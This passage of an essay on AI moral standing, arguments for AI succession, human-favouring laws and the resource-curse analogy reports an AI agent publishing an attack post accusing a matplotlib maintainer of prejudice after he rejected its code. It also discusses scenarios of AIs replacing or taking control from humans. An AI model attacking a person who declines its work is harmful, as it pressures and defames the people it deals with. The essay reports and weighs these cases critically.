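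Designing minds to consent to their own position raises a moral problem. Many people would object if parents edited a child's genes to make her respect her elders. Shulman and Bostrom reply that parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that a well-designed mind might hold such a preference without inner conflict. This answer is reasonable for a mild preference in a mind that lives well, but much worse for a mind built to enjoy servitude.

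People could avoid the problem by never creating super-beneficiaries. Bostrom wrote in 2001 that nobody should create new beings that are expected to harm the interests of existing persons. This view rests on the idea that morality concerns making people happy and gives no reason to make more happy people. In its strict form, the idea implies that nobody today has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, so most philosophers accept only a weaker version. A weaker version can still justify caution about creating super-beneficiaries, but it gives no guidance on how to treat them once they exist.

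### Counting, counting for more, and replacing humans

It takes an extra premise to get from the claim that some AIs may count morally to the claim that they may count for more than people do, and another to conclude that they may rightly replace people. Both premises are easy to overlook.

An AI could count for more because it had more to gain or lose, like the utility monster, or because the same gain mattered more when the AI received it. Shulman and Bostrom call the first kind of being a "super-beneficiary" and the second a "super-patient". Sebo rejects the second possibility in his review *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan* (2019). He holds that everyone with moral standing has it equally. On his view, it may be right to save a human before a mouse if the human has more wellbeing at stake, but not to give the human's wellbeing extra weight. An AI could therefore be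 a super-beneficiary but not a super-patient.

The argument that AIs should replace humans depends on the premise that people should bring about the best total outcome, no matter who loses. Without that premise, an AI's greater claims would not justify killing anyone. A surgeon may believe that five lives matter more than one and still have no right to kill a patient for organs that would save five others. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would have to let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, and that under many ethical theories this would not be required.

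### The case for succession

Some people welcome the prospect of AI taking over from humanity. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody runs the world on humanity's behalf, and that researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power over time. He concludes that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed today's humans. He thinks people can still choose how to see this, and would rather they took pride in AIs as humanity's offspring than feared them as strangers.

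If the inevitability argument's prediction is correct, people have a reason to prepare for succession, but not yet a reason to welcome it. Succession sounds good because it is compared with having offspring, and that comparison depends on what the offspring are like. Parents generally hope that their children will outlive them and do better than they did, but do not usually expect their children to take their home while they are still living in it.

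Others have gone further than Sutton. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. The sentence "We have no affinity for biological humans" appears on a website of the effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu has written that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

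Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) asks what humanity's successors would have to be like. Scott Alexander could accept a galaxy of AIs with their own hopes, art and political squabbles, but not an unconscious machine that turned everything into paperclips. He would want successors to be conscious, to be separate individuals and to care about things like art and philosophy, and he doubts that such AIs will appear by default. He also doubts that people will merge with AIs, because of what happened in chess. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but after that the humans no longer added anything.

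This is a better case for succession than Sutton's because it gives reasons for valuing the successors. But it supports creating such beings without explaining why existing people should have to make way for them. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace anyone by force.

### Williams and loyalty to humanity

Bernard Williams rejected the capacity view. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he argued that favouring humans needs no deeper justification. He held that there is no cosmic standard of who matters. Humans matter more to us, and when we hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, "it's a human being" is reason enough to send help. Critics who say that sentience or reason matters more are also appealing to something humans happen to value, so in Williams's view their position is no better justified. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau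 2016) explains and defends the essay.

Williams tested the capacity view with a story in which aliens who are wiser and better than us conclude that the universe would be improved if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He thought humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a more powerful one. He suspected that believers in the capacity view would have to help the aliens. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find removing humanity the only way to avoid far greater injustice and misery, but if it were, he would side with what was right over his tribe.

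Yet people can resist such aliens without appealing to their own species. In a similar story on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth. He would fight it because humans have rights to life, liberty and property, and he asks whether anyone would call Native Americans racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out. Such rights could belong to any person, human or not. They would not prevent a peaceful decline in which people had fewer children and left the future to machines, but loyalty to humanity would give people a reason to care about that too.

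Williams's defence would allow people to rescue a human first, to spend public money on humans before digital minds and to refuse to hand over the planet. It would not permit cruelty, because he thought human sympathy properly extends to other creatures. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, an anonymous set of teaching notes, objects that people are also loyal to their race and sex, so defenders of loyalty have to explain which kinds are acceptable. Williams distinguished species from race and sex by arguing that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and demand reasons, but animals "will never come of age" in this way. This distinction is much less help against a digital mind that asks why it comes second, because AIs can already speak.

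If humans may favour other humans because they belong to the same group, AIs may favour other AIs for the same reason, and the stronger group gains more from a rule that lets each group favour its own members.

It is also unclear who would count as human. Savulescu imagined finding out that half of the people we know have silicon-based bodies. Hardly anyone would think less of them, and from this he concluded that species does not matter. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not a biological category, and that the silicon people would fit that idea. This answers Savulescu's objection, but it makes the boundary flexible. A machine that had lived among people for decades and shared their jokes and troubles might also come to count as human.

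### Kagan's alternative to speciesism

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he argues that most people are not speciesists. His example, as reported in the blog post *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, is Superman, whom nobody thinks matters less for belonging to another species. Kagan suggests that people care instead about whether someone is a person, meaning a self-aware being that can reason to some degree.

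Some humans with severe brain damage are not persons in this sense. Kagan answers that they could have been, and that this gives them a higher status than an animal with a similar mind. He calls this position modal personism, and says he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan misconstrues his argument.

Another objection, from McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'*, is that if it matters that a being could have been a person, it should matter at least as much that it still could become one. A dog would then qualify too, because gene therapy might one day turn it into a person, and humans would no longer be special. The problem seems worse for AI, because a simple program might become a person after enough further training. Almost any software could then qualify for the same boost in status.

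Kagan's view protects a disabled human against being ranked with an animal, but it gives humans no priority over an AI that is a person, and may give the AI priority over them. In his 2019 book, Kagan allows that status can come in degrees, and suggests multiplying a being's wellbeing by its status to determine how much that wellbeing counts. If a person's status is 1 and a superior AI's is 5, relieving the AI's headache does five times as much good as relieving an equally bad human one. He also thinks the ability to pursue goals is enough for moral standing even without feelings, so AI agents that are not conscious would have standing too.

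He softens this in two ways. First, because people cannot work with endless fine distinctions, he would recognise perhaps five or six levels of status and put all ordinary persons on the same one. A slightly cleverer AI would rank no higher than the bookkeeper. Second, he accepts that a vastly superior being would count for more, but adds that it would still have strong duties to people. Those duties would rule out treating people as raw material, but might not guarantee them an equal share of scarce resources.

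### Special duties to one's own group

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. This is compatible with the capacity view, because people can owe their children more even if those children don't matter more from a neutral point of view. States similarly give more generous welfare to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. By analogy, a human government could put its human citizens first while agreeing that digital minds have equal standing.

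The defence would permit unequal help but not harm. A father may pay for his daughter's schooling and not for her classmate's, but he may not steal the classmate's lunch. A government that relied on special duties could therefore refuse to extend its UBI to newly arrived digital minds, but it could not justify torturing them or making them work for nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom raise two problems with favouring humans as our own kind. First, people have often defended oppression by appealing to their own kind, so any such appeal needs careful scrutiny. Second, special duties depend on relationships, which may not follow species. If people owe more to those who share their social life, an AI that has worked beside them for years as an adviser or assistant may have a stronger claim on them than a human stranger on the other side of the world. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that whoever creates a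 mind with moral standing may have special duties to it, as parents do to their children. These arguments don't undermine a family's duties to its own members, but a general duty to favour humans over AIs is harder to establish.

### Duvenaud's reply

Duvenaud avoids ranking humans and AIs. When 80,000 Hours asked him why it would be bad for humans to lose control, he replied that "in some sense we decide what is morally deserving". He therefore thinks humans should remain able to choose what happens to the future. If they conclude that it should belong to digital minds, they can create such minds. He thinks it would be very surprising if the best possible world required everyone alive now to die or have a terrible time. He wants to prevent a future settled by competition, which he expects to favour beings that pursue growth for its own sake.

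His position would allow humans to give away most of the universe. It would even allow them to hand nearly all decisions to AIs, provided the humans would approve of the results if asked. It would not allow anyone to give up control and merely hope that the results will be good.

Wiblin objected that this seems to assume moral truth depends on what humans think. If some things are good whatever anyone believes, machines might achieve them after humans lose control. Duvenaud answered that whether morality is objective makes little practical difference, because he expects AIs shaped by competition to ignore it either way, as evolution does. This is a good reply to anyone who expects drift to produce something wonderful by accident, but a weaker one to someone who wants to design good successors and then step aside.

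They also disagreed about moral progress. People living a thousand years ago would have done great harm by fixing their values permanently, and we might do the same. Duvenaud called this an optical illusion. We judge the past by our own standards, so it looks worse the further back we go. A future with different values will look worse by those standards too. He therefore wants to preserve present values, but only at an abstract level that leaves room for change. Wiblin compared this to freezing science in the year 1000, which would have been a mistake because there were still facts to discover. Duvenaud's argument fails if ethics also has facts to discover, but nobody has settled whether it does.

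The hardest case for Duvenaud is one Wiblin imagined, in which humans keep control but most people ignore the suffering of digital minds and lock in their exploitation forever. Someone who cared about those minds might prefer the AIs to take over. Duvenaud thought it would be a strange coincidence if giving up control were best, since AIs that took over might mistreat AIs of their own. But that possibility gives the exploited minds no reason to prefer their present owners.

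## Could defending human interests come to count as discrimination?

Duvenaud wants humans to keep the final say over the future, which requires that they be free to argue for it. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that it could one day be "de facto illegal to advocate for speciesist policies". No country has such a law, but the accusation of prejudice against machines already exists.

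The best-known example is Elon Musk's account of a quarrel with Larry Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told a jury in Oakland on April 28 that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015, and that OpenAI exists because of that remark. The details of Musk's account vary. *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* (Fox Business) reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party. Max Tegmark, who shares Musk's worries about AI, also wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that he had heard Page make the accusation, so Page probably did say something of the kind. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case in May, but the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict has no bearing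 on the quarrel.

### What the law would have to change

An insult at a party has no legal effect. For the bookkeeper to break the law by demanding a humans-only pension scheme, a country would normally have to make AIs legal persons, add them to the groups that discrimination law protects, and forbid the unequal treatment she wants. It would also have to make asking for that treatment illegal.

Legal personhood has changed before. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, calls it "a mutable characteristic" in the *Yale Law Journal* and points out that the law has at times tied it to sex and race. Those changes corrected the treatment of human beings, so they are weak evidence that legislators will extend personhood to software. The state bans on AI personhood are only a partial obstacle, since a federal statute would override them. A legislature could also protect AIs without making them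 persons, as cruelty laws protect dogs.

Discrimination law would need more rewriting. The main American law on discrimination at work is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. Its definition of "person" includes corporations, unions and trusts, but the law protects only an "individual", and only against unfair treatment because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A company therefore has to follow the law when it hires, but it cannot claim protection as a rejected applicant. Patent law also uses the word "individual", and a federal appeals court relied on it when refusing to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register his AI system as an inventor. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) explains that the court gave the word its ordinary meaning, a human being, because "person" could include a company.

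An AI agent like Luna therefore meets neither requirement, since it is not an individual and none of the five grounds describes it. Courts sometimes read a listed ground broadly. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex, a reading few members of Congress can have had in mind in 1964. But those workers were already individuals, and none of the grounds offers a similar basis for covering a machine, so Congress would almost certainly have to change the law to protect AI agents.

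The same gap leaves people unprotected when an employer prefers machines. Title VII does not forbid the employer from replacing its staff with AI agents for that reason. It also covers only employers with at least fifteen employees, and only individuals count as employees, so a company with a thousand AI agents and no human staff would have no duties under it.

If Congress did add AI to Title VII's protected categories, the law would restrict more than open refusals to hire machines. Title VII also restricts practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than others, unless the employer can show that the job requires them. A firm that required a handshake at the interview, for example, might have to justify it. However, Congress could protect AIs and still allow some preference for humans. Title VII already lets businesses on or near a reservation give preference in hiring to Native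 Americans who live there. Congress could write a similar exception for humans in places where machines had taken most of the work.

### What happened when companies gained rights

Corporations are the main example of nonhumans gaining constitutional rights. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* traces this to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), which extended the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of "any person" to corporations. The Supreme Court gave no reasons. The chief justice announced before the argument that all the justices agreed on the point, and the court reporter printed his remark at the head of the case.

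Later decisions gave reasons, but not ones about the moral standing of companies. In 1978 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence referendums. It held that the value of speech to the public does not depend on whether the speaker is a company. Character.AI's free-speech defence of its chatbot was similar, and did not depend on the machine feeling anything. (The Future of Life Institute describes corporate personhood as a "thin" kind that stops short of free speech, which is wrong for the United States.)

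Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have used the fiction of corporate personhood to gain privileges while escaping accountability, and that robot rights would let them do more of this. The record supports the worry that rights can spread without much thought, and that they spread where somebody with money wants them to. There is less support for the fear that juristic persons end up equal to humans. Companies still have no right to refuse to incriminate themselves. In 1973 the US Supreme Court upheld an Illinois tax on personal property that companies had to pay and humans did not. Both were "persons" under the Constitution, but the state needed only a reasonable ground for treating them differently.

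On that precedent, a state could refuse a basic income to an AI that had only corporate personhood. A company can sue somebody who tells damaging lies about it, but its personhood does not stop anyone from campaigning to abolish corporations or tax them more heavily than people. An AI would need the protection that the law gives to vulnerable groups of humans to have much hope of successfully challenging a human-only benefit.

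### The comparison with citizens and foreigners

Preference for citizens is the closest existing model for a human-only benefit. Most people consider it natural, and it disadvantages people whom the law fully recognises as persons. American courts have allowed it in some cases and rejected it in others.

Carmen Richardson moved from Mexico to Arizona in 1956 and later became totally disabled. She met every condition for the state's disability benefit except the requirement that non-citizens have lived in the country for fifteen years. When she sued in 1969, she was about two years short. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her. It also struck down a Pennsylvania rule that had denied aid to Elsie Leger, a taxpayer born in Scotland, while her American husband received it.

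The states had argued that they could keep limited welfare money for their own citizens, an argument courts had once accepted. In 1915 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote that a state fighting poverty is "not required to dedicate its own resources to citizens and aliens alike", even if excluding foreigners is ungenerous. The Court held in *Graham* that resident foreigners are a minority who need special protection from the courts, and that saving money does not justify denying them welfare. It added that they pay taxes, may have to serve in the armed forces and contribute to a state's economic growth.

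If Arizona paid every human adult $1,000 a month but rejected an application from an AI that counted as a person under the Constitution, the considerations in *Graham* would not obviously support the rejection.

| Consideration | Foreign resident in 1971 | AI person | Human without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays taxes | Yes | Yes, if the state taxes its earnings | Some, mainly on purchases |
| Could serve in the armed forces | Yes | Probably | Yes, but the army may not need them |
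| Adds to economic growth | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Can vote | No | Probably not | Yes |

The last row creates a problem for proposals like Goldstein and Salib's, which would limit AI voting to protect humans. Courts give some minorities special protection partly because those minorities cannot protect themselves through elections, so denying AIs the vote would strengthen the AIs' case in court. Arizona's best reply would probably be that AIs could copy themselves until the payments were too small for a human to live on. Preventing that is a more important aim than saving money.

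Federal benefits follow a different rule. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), three immigrants over 65 challenged a law that kept non-citizens out of part of Medicare unless they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It held that Congress has no duty to give all foreigners the benefits it gives to citizens, and may decide that a foreigner's claim grows with the person's ties to the country. It accepted that the five-year requirement caused hardship to people who fell just short of it, but thought Congress had to draw a line somewhere.

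The Court gave Congress more freedom than Arizona because the federal government controls immigration and foreign relations. That reason may not apply to an AI that a company trained in California, since the AI has not immigrated. It is therefore unclear whether Congress could reserve a basic income for humans if Arizona could not. The idea of growing ties could also work against humans in time, since an AI that had run a local hospital's accounts for twenty years would have stronger ties than most new arrivals.

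A foreigner can wait five years or become a citizen, but an AI cannot become human. A human-only rule would therefore exclude AIs permanently for something they could not change, which makes it look more like a rule about race. But both cases concerned foreigners who were accepted as persons under the Constitution, and in *Graham* nobody disputed this. A court that wanted to uphold a human-only benefit could distinguish the cases on that ground, without reaching the harder questions.

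Later events suggest that such protection can spread quickly and then stall. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court used *Graham* to strike down New York's limits on student aid for resident foreigners. Tirres's *The Unfinished Revolution for Immigrant Civil Rights* reports that non-citizens and their lawyers overturned hundreds of discriminatory laws, but that progress slowed after a few years. By 1979 the Court was letting states keep foreigners out of police jobs and many teaching jobs. In 1996 Congress cut many legal immigrants off from food stamps and from cash support for elderly and disabled people. Politicians campaigned openly for those cuts, which shows that Americans were still free to demand more preferences for citizens even where the law forbade some.

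### Speech law in America and Europe

That freedom rests on the First Amendment. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments have been able to punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause it immediately and is likely to succeed. The Supreme Court has also refused to create a general exception for hate speech, most recently in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). "Pensions for humans only" would therefore be lawful speech even if AIs had every protection that people have. The main exception would be at work, where employers must stop serious harassment of protected employees. If AI agents ever counted as employees, a firm might have to discipline somebody who constantly abused them, but it would not have to discipline the bookkeeper for carrying a placard at the weekend.

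European countries restrict speech more than the United States does. A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to make it a crime to incite violence or hatred in public against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Many countries also protect other groups. Germany's law covers "sections of the population", and in 2020 an appeal court in Cologne held that this includes women. AIs are not part of any population in the ordinary sense, so a legislature would probably have to add them to the law, but it would face no constitutional limit as strong as the First Amendment.

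Even then, asking for preference would not by itself amount to inciting hatred, though a campaign can do both. The party of the Belgian politician Daniel Féret demanded that Belgians and other Europeans have priority for welfare, and its leaflets also portrayed immigrants as criminals out to exploit the country. The Belgian courts sentenced him to community service and barred him from standing for office for ten years. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The majority objected to his portrayal of immigrants and did not hold that a preference for citizens was hateful in itself. If a European country protected AIs in the same way, the bookkeeper could probably still campaign for human-only pensions. She would risk conviction if her leaflets also called machines vermin, and the close vote suggests that she could not be sure which statements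 would count as incitement.

### Disapproval without a law

Most of what Duvenaud feared when he said "de facto illegal" could happen without any of these legal changes. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so a social media platform could add AIs to the groups its hate-speech policy protects by changing a sentence. Title VII does not protect political opinion, and as passed in 1964 it specifically let employers refuse to hire members of the Communist Party. Some states, including California, protect workers' political activity, but in much of the country a private employer could dismiss the bookkeeper for campaigning against AI rights.

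An employee's reasons for favoring humans might make a difference, because Title VII protects religious belief. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, the sponsor of Ohio's bill on AI personhood was certain that AI would never have inner experience, and he cited "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image, as his reason. An employee who shared that belief would have some protection, while a colleague who supported the same policy for Williams's reason, loyalty to humanity, might have none. British law treats the two more equally because it also protects serious philosophical beliefs. In 2020 an employment tribunal in England held that ethical veganism qualifies, and loyalty to humanity might qualify on similar grounds.

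An AI agent has already accused a person of discriminating against machines. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free software library for drawing charts. In early 2026, he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because only humans could contribute to that task. The agent then published a post attacking him. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post used "the language of oppression and justice" and accused him of prejudice.

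Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code so that volunteers are not overwhelmed, a reason unrelated to the worth of machines. The project had also set this task aside for beginners, and he had spent longer describing the problem than he would have needed to fix it so that a new programmer could learn from it. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post without his explanation. That is his impression of a self-selected group, and he did not know whether a human had told the agent to write the post. Even so, the episode shows that an accusation of bias against AI can persuade some people when it is well written, and that an agent can produce one with very little effort.

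Shambaugh worried that if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his application, the system might find the post, sympathise with another AI and report that he was prejudiced. (A later section covers whether AI systems do favour one another.) The danger would be greater if many employers relied on the same system. If a hundred firms judge the bookkeeper's campaigning separately and ten reject her for it, she can still apply to the other ninety. But if all hundred use one screening model and it marks her down, she is shut out of every firm without any official ban.

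Companies that make such systems have a commercial reason not to let this happen, because most of their customers are human and would be annoyed by a chatbot that scolded them for putting people first. That reason would weaken as people lost their wages. Duvenaud also pointed out that whoever controls how ChatGPT presents a controversial subject largely sets the default view of it, so a policy change at one or two developers could shift what many people consider acceptable.

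### How many people would agree with the charge

Few Americans now seem likely to think that putting humans first is prejudice. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters by the Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, 77 per cent said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood, cites these figures.

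The wording of the question matters a great deal. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that favours legal rights for sentient beings, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for *sentient* AI. One in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 69 per cent wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. The two surveys are compatible, because many people seem to accept a version of the capacity view, doubt that it applies to today's machines and would prefer that nobody built machines it would apply to. Support for AI rights could therefore grow without a change in people's values if more of them came to believe that AI can feel.

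Legislators have been even more one-sided. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 to deny AI personhood. But legislators can support such bills for reasons other than the standing of machines. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Straight Arrow News that he wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents. In Washington State, a legislator introduced a bill after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would deny legal status to AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather.

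Support for a law can also fade, even if it passed by a wide margin. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. Only about a quarter of Americans then supported same-sex marriage. By 2015 most did, and the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide. Campaigners for AI rights hope for a similar change. The United Foundation for AI Rights compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. The Future of Life Institute objects that such comparisons present the interests of AI companies as a civil-rights cause and make opponents look backward. Opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly, but the people seeking that right had families and friends who could vote in their support.

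Some people already feel that sort of loyalty to a chatbot. Most of the users whose protests brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 were complaining about losing something they valued. The claim that the model had rights became more prominent in early 2026, when OpenAI retired it again. According to the Future of Life Institute, some supporters of the "Save 4o" campaign argued that replacing the model was cruel and violated its rights. This time OpenAI did not bring the model back. It said that only 0.1 per cent of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which would have been several hundred thousand people.

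## Do governments treat people well only when they need them?

The First Amendment lets the bookkeeper campaign for human-only pensions, but it doesn't oblige anyone in power to listen. According to the dependence argument, governments listen to people like her because citizens supply most of the state's money and nearly all of its soldiers. If that is right, citizens' rights should grow or shrink with the share of revenue and force they supply, a prediction that can be tested against history.

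Oil is the closest test so far, because it can bring a government a lot of money while employing few people. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mainly on such income and not on its citizens' work.

### Oil and democracy across countries

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that relied more on oil exports scored lower for democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. Relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of the economy, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Equal reliance on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower it,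 which fits the dependence argument, because farming employs many people and sends less money straight to the state.

The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people that found a field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its average income had been $800 a year, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

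His evidence on why oil makes countries less democratic is weaker. If rulers grant rights in return for taxes, oil should reduce democracy by letting them tax less. Governments that raised less of their revenue from ordinary taxes were less democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Controlling for government spending, which can buy off opposition, reduced it by 7 per cent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have a larger share of their workers serving in them.

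### What changes when researchers follow each country over time

Oil states may differ from other states in ways that Ross's statistics missed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. In eight of the 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. In 19 it tended to rise, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also tested a set of 163 countries and found no harm to democracy from oil. Ten years earlier, Ross had reported in a footnote to his paper that the oil effect lost statistical significance once he allowed for each country's fixed characteristics.

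Both methods can mislead. Imagine two neighbouring countries that both start at 20 on a democracy scale from 0 to 100. One strikes oil and rises to 30 over the next thirty years, while the other has no oil and rises to 60. Anyone who follows only the oil state will see democracy increase with oil and miss that the country ended up 30 points behind its neighbour. Now suppose the oil state started at 5, because a royal family already held all the power, and its neighbour started at 35. If both gained 25 points, they would again finish at 30 and 60. Anyone who compared them only at the end would blame oil for a gap that existed before the oil was found.

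In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data with this in mind. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but other countries had democratized much more. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil states.

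Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. This supports the dependence argument, since it suggests that the harm came from oil money reaching the treasury rather than from having oil. But Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, and the effect they found is modest. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 a person went with a fall of between one and five points out of 100 over five years, depending on the year they assumed the change began.

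If governments treat people better when they need them, rights should recover as oil production declines and governments depend more on their people. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tracked 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers, and about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive.

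That is the best evidence for the dependence argument, because the prediction could easily have failed. But there is another possible explanation. A ruler who runs short of money needs his taxpayers more, but he also has less to spend on the officers and officials who keep him in power, and that alone might bring him down. Also, compared with countries that have no oil, the states that peaked after 1980 had mostly just stopped falling further behind.

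Researchers still disagree about how oil affects politics, and Brooks and Kurtz's *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* suggests that the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that oil had not transformed politics in Guyana, a recent producer, in the way the theory predicts. The claim that has held up best is that oil helps dictatorships last, a narrow claim that Ross himself favoured in a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

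### Norway and Saudi Arabia

When Norway began producing oil in 1973, it already had a long record of democracy, a competent civil service, established industries and a strong labour movement, according to *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011). Each group could block another's attempt to grab the oil money. Most voters also had a reason to prefer public services to tax cuts, which would have favoured the rich. Norwegians got good health care and expensive petrol, whereas politicians in many less democratic oil states provide cheap petrol and neglect the hospitals.

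Saudi Arabia had none of these protections. Ibn Saud united the kingdom by conquest and proclaimed it in 1932, six years before prospectors found large quantities of oil. It had no elected parliament, no legal unions and little industry. In the data that Andersen and colleagues used, its score of 0.013 for 1975 to 1978, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the lowest of any of the 36 countries in any year. The Saudis had never had democracy, and oil gave the royal family the means to keep ruling without it.

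Norway and Saudi Arabia differ in almost everything, so comparing them is weak evidence that sound institutions let a country handle sudden wealth safely. It is also a poor basis for concluding that today's democracies might handle AI as Norway handled oil. Simon Lermen raised the same objection to a comparison between Norway and Congo in a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about AI.

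Masi and Ricciuti (2019) offer a better comparison in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. They compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries peaked, with a weighted blend of countries that had no large oil finds and had followed a similar path until then. On average, the 12 countries ended up about 8 per cent less democratic than their blends. But India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, did not change significantly.

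This is encouraging for democracies, but neither India nor Colombia has ever depended on oil for most of its revenue. Norway has more oil wealth, but it still needed its people. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, against about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Between 1970 and 2006 the share of Norwegian adults in the labour force rose from about 65 to 80 per cent, mainly because women took jobs and the state provided childcare. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share out a windfall while nearly everyone works. Nobody knows whether it would have treated its citizens as well if most of them had been idle.

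### Benefits without rights

People can lose political rights without losing benefits. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

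Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion. Although he did not need people's taxes, he had good reason to win them over so that they would not join the rebels. People in Mohseni's model have the same kind of leverage.

The Gulf states complicate the dependence argument in another way. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents and do most of the work. The economy would stop without them, yet they have far fewer rights than the citizens, who receive free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs. Citizenship has mattered more there than economic usefulness. That should reassure anyone who expects humans to keep the status of citizens and machines to have that of migrant workers, although Qatar's citizens are few and its rulers can afford to be generous to them.

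### Why the vote spread

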